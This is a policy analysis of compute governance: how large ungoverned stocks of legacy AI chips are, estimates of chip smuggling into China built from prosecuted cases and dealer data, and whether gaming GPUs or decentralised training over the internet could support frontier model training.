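Growth of 2.5-fold a year cannot continue for long without an enormous increase in spending, so slower growth rates deserve equal attention. The shares below assume that all new capacity is governed, except in the last column, which assumes that 90 per cent is.

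| Yearly growth of stock | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Ungoverned after 3 years, if 90% of new capacity is governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 94% | 49 million H100e |
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% | 88% | 34 million H100e |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 70% | 25 million H100e |

Slower growth lowers the governed share because there are fewer new chips to outweigh the old ones. It also reduces the amount of ungoverned capacity, because fewer new chips fall outside the requirement. A government that measured its progress only by coverage would consider slow growth a failure, even though it would face half as much ungoverned capacity as under fast growth.

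If spending on AI chips stopped growing, the stock would still grow quickly at first. Suppose spending had levelled off after 2025, so that the capacity sold each year rose by only 30 per cent, entirely because of better chips. Because 2025 sales were so large relative to the stock, fully governed new chips would still have made up 46 per cent of total capacity after one year, 66 per cent after two and 77 per cent after three.

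### What delay costs

Rapid growth in the stock of chips shrinks the share made up of old chips once a requirement begins, but it also means that delaying the requirement leaves more of them. A requirement that took effect at the end of 2023 would have left 1.6 million H100e of legacy chips, enough for about ten training runs the size of Grok 4. One that took effect two years later would have left 20 million, enough for 125. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, each further quarter of delay adds about 26 per cent to the legacy stock.

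The mechanisms also take time to build. The estimate that Ansari cites, of 18 months to 4 years for development, would have severe consequences if the work began at the end of 2026 and the stock then stood at 50 million H100e:

| Development time | Legacy stock at 2.5-fold growth | Legacy stock at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 million H100e | 50 million H100e |
| 18 months | 200 million H100e | 92 million H100e |
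| 4 years | 2 billion H100e | 250 million H100e |

The economy may not be able to support the growth needed to reach 2 billion, so the figure is more useful as a warning about a long delay than as a forecast. Even at 1.5-fold annual growth, a four-year wait would multiply the legacy stock fivefold.

New circuitry also has to be ready in time for a new chip's design. The A100 first shipped in June 2020, the H100 in late 2022 and Blackwell in late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Rubin followed in 2026. A mechanism that just misses one generation might therefore be delayed two years until the next. At recent growth rates, the legacy stock would by then be about six times as large. Updates within a generation could shorten the delay. The B300, an improved B200 that Nvidia introduced in mid-2025, has a different logic die (the silicon that does the computing).

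Once a new generation of chips goes on sale, it quickly makes up most of the capacity sold. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Blackwell's share of the capacity Nvidia sold rose from 41 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to 77, 87 and 95 per cent over the next three quarters. Hopper had replaced Ampere at almost the same speed. If every designer adopted governed chips at the same time, and their share of sales grew as Blackwell's did, coverage would be about 47 per cent instead of 60 after the first year, and 79 per cent instead of 84 after the second.

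This is faster than the four years given in Ansari's source for new chips to become widespread. The difference suggests that most of the avoidable delay comes from agreeing on a mechanism and developing it. Replacing the old stock would take less time, as long as the industry kept growing quickly.

Chipmakers could start earlier by using firmware to load the simple checks that CNAS proposed onto chips they are still producing, without waiting for a new design. If sales continued to grow at the recent rate, starting 18 months sooner would cut the legacy stock to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. However, firmware checks would give weaker protection than a new design would against an owner who tampers with the chip.

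### How long old chips keep working

The model assumes that legacy chips are never retired. Real chips wear out, but estimates of their lifespan differ widely. Epoch AI compares two records of failures in large clusters. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia Titan GPUs for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one failure per GPU every nine years.

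Chips should on average last longer than either of these intervals, because many failures do not destroy the chip. The H100 record also covers less than two months, which is too short to show how chips wear out with age. Epoch AI settled on an average life of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and also tested averages of three and nine years.

The choice made little difference to its estimate of the whole stock, which grew 2.3-fold a year in every case, because new purchases far outweighed failures. For legacy chips the choice matters much more, since no new purchases replace those that fail. Applying the three lifespans to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and treating each year's sales as if they took place in the middle of the year, gives the following:

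| Average life | Still working after 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.8 million H100e | 0.7 million H100e | almost none |
| 5 years | 15 million H100e | 5.8 million H100e | 0.7 million H100e |
| 9 years | 20 million H100e | 19 million H100e | 15 million H100e |

On the middle assumption, failures remove only a quarter of the legacy stock in three years, partly because most of these chips were nearly new at the start. After seven years, about 0.7 million H100e would remain, enough for four runs the size of Grok 4. If chips lasted nine years on average, most of the stock would still be working then. A government that planned to wait for legacy chips to fail would need to know which of these cases is closest to the truth, and the two failure records are not enough to determine that.

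### When owners retire chips that still work

Owners may stop using a chip long before it breaks. They spread its cost over a set number of years in their accounts, but a chip with no remaining book value can still train a model. Whether they switch it off depends on what its work earns, what it costs to run and what else they could do with the space and electricity.

Owners have little reason to replace an H100 just to save electricity. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and matching its capacity takes about 475 watts on B200s or 1,270 on A100s. If the rest of the data centre doubles the power draw, as Epoch AI estimates, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for one H100e would cost about $980 on an H100, $1,780 on A100s and $670 on B200s. But buying the B200s, at $37,000 a chip spread over five years, would add about $2,900 a year per H100e.

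On these figures, keeping either of the older chips running is cheaper than replacing it. Replacing A100s would save money only if electricity cost more than about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour, and replacing H100s only above about 74 cents. The calculation leaves out staff, repairs, networking and the cost of borrowing, and the answer will change as newer chips become cheaper and more efficient.

A power shortage can force the decision earlier. An owner who cannot obtain more electricity could get about 2.7 times as much computing from the same supply by replacing A100s with B200s, or about 1.5 times as much by replacing H100s with B200s. The old chips might then still work when they leave the building.

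Recent market evidence suggests that demand for older chips remains strong. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in 2026. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. About two-thirds of Colossus 1's capacity was in place by February 2025, so much of its equipment was probably more than a year old when Anthropic took it over. Nvidia was still selling new H100s and H200s in late 2025, three years after the first H100s shipped. This evidence is indirect, and a tight market may be leading owners to keep using chips they would otherwise have replaced.

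A chip stays in the ungoverned stock after its owner retires it for economic reasons, because it can be resold. Epoch AI reports that A100s and H100s appear to have sold for about half their original price two years after release. It also thinks its dataset probably counts some chips twice, because second-hand chips turn up in new clusters. Resale may make chips harder to regulate by moving them from a large company with good records to a buyer nobody is monitoring.

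A government training a model in secret might also accept running costs that no business would, but using old chips would still make its task harder. A 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's would need 160,000 H100s or about 500,000 A100s. That is roughly half of all the A100s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold from 2022 onwards, including the version it made for China. The A100s would draw about 490 megawatts, compared with 270 for the H100s, which would make the site considerably harder to hide.

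## How many chips are smuggled or resold beyond official view?

The best available estimate is that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The true figure could be less than half of that or more than double. A chip sold lawfully can also end up with someone unknown to both its maker and the regulator.

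### Legal resale, the grey market and smuggling

When a cloud company sells used servers to another firm, the chip maker's sales records still list the cloud company as the holder. A regulator with the power to demand both firms' invoices could trace the chips to their new owner. Tracing them gets harder with each resale, particularly if a company in the chain has closed or is in another country. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership for controlled chips.

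Grey-market dealers sell chips outside the maker's authorised channels. Their sales can be legal, but they have little reason to tell the maker who their customers are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. A dealer there can therefore openly advertise chips that someone else smuggled in.

Smugglers file false information. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a computer supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, the indictment alleges false end-user documents, shipments through Malaysia and Singapore, and re-export to Chinese buyers. If these allegations are true, the paperwork named companies that never meant to use the chips as their end users, and a regulator would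 have had no obvious reason to look for the chips elsewhere.

The same chip can be part of more than one of these flows. A smuggler might buy it second-hand and then pass it to a Chinese dealer, so figures for smuggling and grey-market sales overlap.

### The known cases

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 starts from a list of cases in 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists have made public, excluding attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips. Many were Blackwells, so their combined computing power is about 282,000 H100e. That is about a quarter of the computing power China is thought to have acquired by importing chips legally or making its own.

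Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI counts 141,000 for the case against three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, which the US Justice Department announced in March 2026. It counts another 111,000 for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Both cases rest on allegations. A case involving a company called Hao Global ended in a plea deal, but it concerned only 1,776 H100s.

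Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but the diversions to China that they specifically describe total at least $510 million over a few weeks in spring 2025. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the two sums. Epoch AI reads other passages of the indictment as suggesting that at least half of the chips reached China. One of the accused, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). The company itself is not charged.

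### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI first reduces the list to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. It assumes that the reporting is about 80 per cent accurate overall, that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, and that Megaspeed diverted between zero and 50,000 chips. It then scales the result up to allow for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that 10 to 80 per cent of smuggling is discovered, with a central value of 25 per cent.

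No direct evidence supports the 25 per cent detection rate, so Epoch AI took guidance from the rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects investigators to uncover a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. However, enforcement has been short of money. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double BIS's annual export enforcement budget.

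The estimated total depends heavily on how much smuggling is detected. In a rough calculation, using the midpoint for each of the two large cases gives about 190,000 H100e, and the 80 per cent accuracy assumption reduces that to about 150,000. The total is then 1.5 million if a tenth of smuggling is detected, 600,000 if a quarter is, and 190,000 if four-fifths is. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain input, gave a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about how much smuggling goes undetected.

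Epoch AI also estimated the number of smuggled chips from dealers' sales inside China. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. For that year Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Seventy-five vendors selling 1,600 chips each, roughly the middle of both ranges, would sell 120,000. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade.

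For 2025, this method allows for bigger dealers between April and July, when the United States was restricting sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in those months. Over both years, the method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

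Averaging the two simulations produces the published estimate of 660,000 and narrows the 90 per cent range to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods have different errors. Both draw on some of the same news reports, so the published range may understate the uncertainty.

### How the estimates compare

The main earlier estimate, which CNAS made in June 2025, was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled smuggling both through shell companies that re-export small orders and through cloud companies that act as fronts for large ones. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this information patchy and probably unreliable.

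Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, later extended CNAS's estimate to 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100e, with their 90 per cent ranges. The single-year medians do not add up exactly to the medians for both years.

| Period | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
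| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the dealer market. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

According to Epoch AI, the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their total computing power tripled. Roughly half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells. Smuggled chips' share of the AI computing power sold worldwide rose only from 3 per cent in 2024 to just under 4 per cent in 2025, because the legal market grew almost as fast.

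The effect on China is much larger. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of the country's total AI compute at Epoch AI's median estimate, and most of it at the top of its range. Whether they could support a frontier training run depends on how many one developer could collect. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 55 per cent of the smuggled chips at the bottom of the range, 24 per cent at the median and 10 per cent at the top. Reports of dealers filling orders for 200 or 300 chips suggest that many buyers are small. But the two largest alleged operations handled tens of thousands of chips each, and there is little public evidence of who finally received them.

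### Customs and procurement records

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on criminal cases or dealers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion difference consisted of AI servers at the price per H100e implied by the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the median estimate.

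Epoch AI describes this pattern as consistent with smuggling but does not call it proof. Countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons. Importing countries commonly record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they expect the goods to go. China could therefore record a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, even if Malaysia recorded no export to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

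Searches for individual transactions find far less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Together these are worth less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the available documents explicitly mention.

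Customs officers intercept some shipments. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian officials seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to AP's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). They suspect that a syndicate was behind five attempted operations, including one in June that involved 72 servers. They have described the servers' destination only as another Asian country.

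### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 missing chips is the difference. Those chips could be in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, so they are not necessarily in China.

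US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so they now need licences for US exports and will probably not get them. The department cited a risk that chips could reach unauthorised users, without finding that any had. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary is also on the list, says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

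The news site The Information reported a much larger alleged case, in which a network linked to Megaspeed helped move about 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Outlook India. If true, it could nearly double the capacity in the known cases. It would not necessarily raise Epoch AI's estimated total, because Epoch AI already assumed that about three-quarters of smuggling had yet to come to light.

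Nvidia long maintained that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China. In March 2026, two senators asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether public remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had misled officials deciding on export licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang changed his position on chip smuggling in December 2026. In a closed session with House committee leaders on 1 December, he acknowledged that some American AI chips had gone to China in breach of the rules. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that, according to a congressman who was present, Huang did not specifically mention Nvidia's chips. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were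 smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He said this probably happened far down the supply chain, with "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

Huang testified that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed and had found no proof of smuggling (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He also said that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres (WKYU, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Nvidia now accepts that smuggling happens, but the hearing did not establish how many chips are involved or whether Megaspeed diverted any.

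More direct evidence comes from a server rack holding 72 Blackwell chips that was found in a data centre in Shanghai. Its assembler, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte says it shipped the rack legally in late 2025, with export permits and an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Financing documents linked the server to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. Sales records can lead back to the first buyer once someone finds the hardware, but in this case they did not show that the rack had moved.

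### The second-hand market

The largest alleged smuggling cases involve new servers, but used chips will become a more important source as the world's stock ages. Higher prices in China give dealers a reason to move them there. Outside China, two-year-old models seem to sell for about half their original price, whereas Epoch AI estimates that smuggled equipment inside China can sell for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. One broker reportedly arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including the servers. The rise in GPU rental prices in 2026 has probably raised used chip prices too, which would narrow the gap.

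Sellers in China range from small traders to wholesalers. The server listings that CNAS found in 2024 offered about 1,200 GPUs on average, and the listings for separate cards offered about 400. Outside China, the largest potential sellers are the five American companies that own most of the world's AI chips. They owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. When one of them retires a working chip, it can move the chip to lighter work, sell it or scrap it.

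Most of these chips are still too new and too profitable to retire. Nvidia's GPUs are the most likely to find outside buyers, since they fit standard servers and run widely used software, whereas Google built its TPUs around its own data centres. If the five companies eventually sold a tenth of their capacity, that would be about 1.4 million H100e, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. A registry could record most of those sales with little effort as they happened, because only five sellers would have to report them. Reconstructing the sales years later would be much harder.

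### What a hardware mechanism would change

Nvidia had to inspect Megaspeed's sites to count its chips, and Gigabyte could trace its rack only after someone had found it in Shanghai. Location verification could reveal a problem much earlier. If a chip moved from Malaysia to China, its signed replies would take too long to reach a server near its registered address. If the new holder disconnected it, the replies would stop. The missing replies would show which chip was missing, and therefore who bought it, but not where it was.

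This matters most when the same buyer keeps ordering. Prosecutors say the purchases in the Supermicro case went on for two years, and Epoch AI reads the indictment as describing a scheme that grew over time. If those allegations are right, a regulator who learned within weeks that the first chips had stopped reporting could have blocked the later and larger orders. With an operating licence, the diverted chips would also stop working.

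CNAS proposed that BIS make location checks a condition of export, so that owners outside the United States would periodically have to prove their chips are not in China. BIS now has more opportunity to impose this condition. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, US rules have required licences since 19 November 2026 for high-end AI chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies and their subsidiaries. The exemptions would need attention, since a chip that enters a country without a licence can still leave it later.

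A location check does not reveal who is using a chip. US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power in Southeast Asian data centres, and Epoch AI leaves these rentals out of its smuggling estimate. A chip in Malaysia would pass every location check even if a customer in China were using it to train a model. Detecting this would require usage records from the chip or the cloud company.

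None of this helps much with chips that smugglers have already delivered, because their holders have no reason to install new firmware. If those chips last five years on average, about 500,000 of the 660,000 H100e would still be working at the end of 2028 and about 200,000 at the end of 2030. Even 200,000 would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4.

New smuggling could soon exceed this older stock. If smugglers took the same share of worldwide sales in 2026 as in 2025, and sales grew 2.5-fold, another 1.2 million H100e would reach China that year. Epoch AI does not forecast this. It notes that the United States has formally loosened its controls, which could reduce demand for smuggled chips, and that investigators have disrupted several large operations.

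## Could gaming GPUs and other scattered chips support frontier training?

Gaming GPUs and small, scattered groups of data-centre chips are unlikely to support a frontier training run this decade. The largest documented training run over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. But a few dozen gaming cards can already run a capable model that someone else has trained, or fine-tune it (train it a little further for a new purpose).

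### How a gaming card compares with a data-centre chip

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, though shops have often charged more. The table compares it with the B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip, using Nvidia's specifications for both.

| | RTX 5090 | B200 | B200 ÷ RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $2,000 | $37,000 | 18 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 210 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 11 |
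| Memory | 32 GB | 180 GB | 6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 4 |
| Link to other chips | 0.13 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 14 |

At these prices, a dollar spent on gaming cards buys more of everything in the table, including about 1.7 times as much speed and more than three times as much memory. But eighteen small cards can do the work of one large chip only if they exchange data quickly, and splitting the work among more cards gives them more data to exchange.

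A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because the chips must store both the parameter and the information used to adjust it. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, which would fill 35 RTX 5090s but only seven B200s. Intermediate results take up more memory.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, limits how fast each chip can work. The links between chips also limit how fast a group of them can work. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips inside a data-centre server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, while separate servers exchange tens. Developers divide the work so that the heaviest traffic uses the fastest connections. Recent gaming cards lack the fast link inside the server, so they spend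 more of their time waiting for data, which reduces the benefit of their low price and high peak speed.

### How large a stockpile China could build

Erich Grunewald's 2024 IAPS study, *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, estimated how many gaming cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035 and what they could train with them. US rules required a licence to export high-end gaming cards to China but allowed an exception for cards not "designed or marketed for use in data centers", so buyers had partial legal access to them.

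Grunewald simulated three scenarios:

- **Baseline:** buyers import cards legally and hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. He thought this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked and policy on gaming cards stayed much the same.
- **Massive investment:** buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. He considered this implausible, because imports on such a scale would probably bring countermeasures, and used it as an upper bound.
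- **Improved enforcement:** buyers have less access to legal imports and must get some of their cards through illicit trade.

He reviewed the technical literature and interviewed specialists in distributed computing to estimate how well the cards would train large models. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. But he estimated that a data-centre GPU would train large models about three times faster than a gaming card in 2025, and about five times faster by 2035. At a tenth of the price and a third of the speed, the 2025 gaming card would still be better value before the buyer pays for servers, networking and electricity.

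A well-resourced effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, though better policy and enforcement could cut that number by about two-thirds. Together, the cards would probably provide a fifth or less of the computing power that Grunewald expected from China's own AI chips. That would not be enough to keep up with the frontier, but he thought it would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the compute he then expected GPT-5 to use.

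The gaming card's advantage in speed per dollar appears to have fallen below Grunewald's range since 2024, to about 1.7 times for 16-bit work, and it would disappear if the RTX 5090 cost about $3,400. Grunewald compared the stockpile with models trained on tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs, but the more recent Grok 4 took the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s for three months. Assuming 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, as earlier for the H100, a run of that size would take about 770,000 RTX 5090s. They would cost about $1.5 billion at the launch price, against $5.4 billion for the H100s. But the cards alone would draw about 440 megawatts, and slower links would make 40 per cent utilisation hard to reach.

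Grunewald cited news reports that Chinese workshops were adding memory to gaming cards and rebuilding them for data centres. Workshops have since sold RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. This lets each card hold a larger piece of a model but does not speed up its link to other cards. After the United States set new limits on the memory bandwidth of chips sold to China, Nvidia released the RTX 5090D V2, a Chinese version of its top gaming card, in August 2025. It has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and three-quarters of the bandwidth.

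Chinese developers have also obtained better chips through smuggling and renting. Smugglers are thought to have delivered the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and matching their 16-bit speed would take about 3.1 million RTX 5090s. Chinese companies can also legally rent data-centre chips in Southeast Asia. IAPS had listed smuggling, rented computing and domestic chips as the main factors that would decide whether anyone turned to gaming cards. Smuggling and renting have made a large stockpile of those cards less attractive than it looked in 2024.

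### How training over slow links works

A stockpiler would bring the cards together, but someone could instead leave chips where they are and connect them over the internet. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every batch of data. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that this happens several times a second.

Home internet connections are far too slow for frontier training. A typical one uploads about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, each update to a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

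The main solution is to exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, training proceeds in rounds:

1. Each group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy separately for many steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each group sends out the total change it has made to its copy.
4. All groups average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and start again.

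Douillard and colleagues found that groups could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold. Developers can also make each exchange smaller by sending only the largest changes, rounding them to fewer digits and saving the remainder for a later round. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined these techniques. Their groups trained for 20 minutes and then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates compressed more than 146-fold, at internet speeds available in some homes. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5 per cent of the time.

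DiLoCo requires each group to hold the whole model, and a single gaming card can hold only a small one. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research instead divided their model's layers into seven stages. Each machine held one stage and passed its results to a machine holding the next, with the data between stages compressed about 100-fold. This arrangement suits larger models better. Doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend less of their time waiting for data.

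These methods use compute less efficiently, because averaging several separately trained copies of a model is less effective than training one. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups suggests they would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested this at close to that scale.

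### The largest runs so far

The training compute figures for the first two runs in the table are estimates from a common rule of thumb, which is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from) and then by six. The developers measured the third figure themselves.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4's compute ÷ this run's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
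| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 16,000 |

Against the informal estimate of 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for the largest run of 2026, Covenant-72B is about 2,700 times smaller.

Covenant-72B was trained on data-centre chips, not gaming cards. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight B200s. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on the same test, about what guessing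 would achieve, so completing a large decentralised run does not guarantee a useful model.

Pluralis-8B is the better evidence about gaming cards. The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026, and for about the last five weeks anyone with a suitable card and a fast enough connection could apply to join. Of the 330 contributed machines, 55 per cent used RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, and the rest used workstation cards or a related data-centre model. Up to about 60 contributed machines took part at a time, alongside 44 that Pluralis ran itself. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the training closely followed a reference run in a data centre. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a system of H100s would have.

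Scaling this up to the frontier would take more than 700,000 machines if efficiency stayed the same. Pluralis-8B averaged about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a 90-day run the size of Grok 4's would need about 7,000 times that. This estimate is close to the 770,000 RTX 5090s calculated above. Pluralis also requires each machine to have at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection, and many gaming computers would not qualify.

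*DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second network. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company that says it developed the technology with China Mobile, calls this the largest decentralised AI model on record. It has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but a model with many parameters can still take little compute to train if it is trained on few tokens. 0G Labs has started retraining the model in public and has promised to release its weights and checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), which would let others check the claim.

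### Could decentralised training catch up?

Aarne and Petrie think that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible. Epoch AI believes developers could already combine existing techniques to train much larger models over the internet, and doubts only that they can gather enough chips. The two 2026 runs give some support to Epoch AI's view of the engineering, since slow links and unreliable participants did not stop either one. They provide much less evidence about how efficiency would hold up with thousands of groups.

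Epoch AI concludes from two precedents for gathering chips that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at its peak. A network that fast could complete about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network is worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of the same value could support a training run of about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than the informal estimate for the largest run of 2026. However, Bitcoin pays its participants, and a training network would have to find a way to do the same.

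It estimates that the compute used in decentralised runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020, against fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks growth this fast could last three to six years, so it may end before then. Recent growth has probably been slower. INTELLECT-1, a decentralised run that its developers reported in December 2024, used about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Covenant-72B used eight times as much 15 months later, or about fivefold growth a year. Two runs are a poor basis for a trend, but at that rate decentralised training would keep pace with the frontier without closing the gap.

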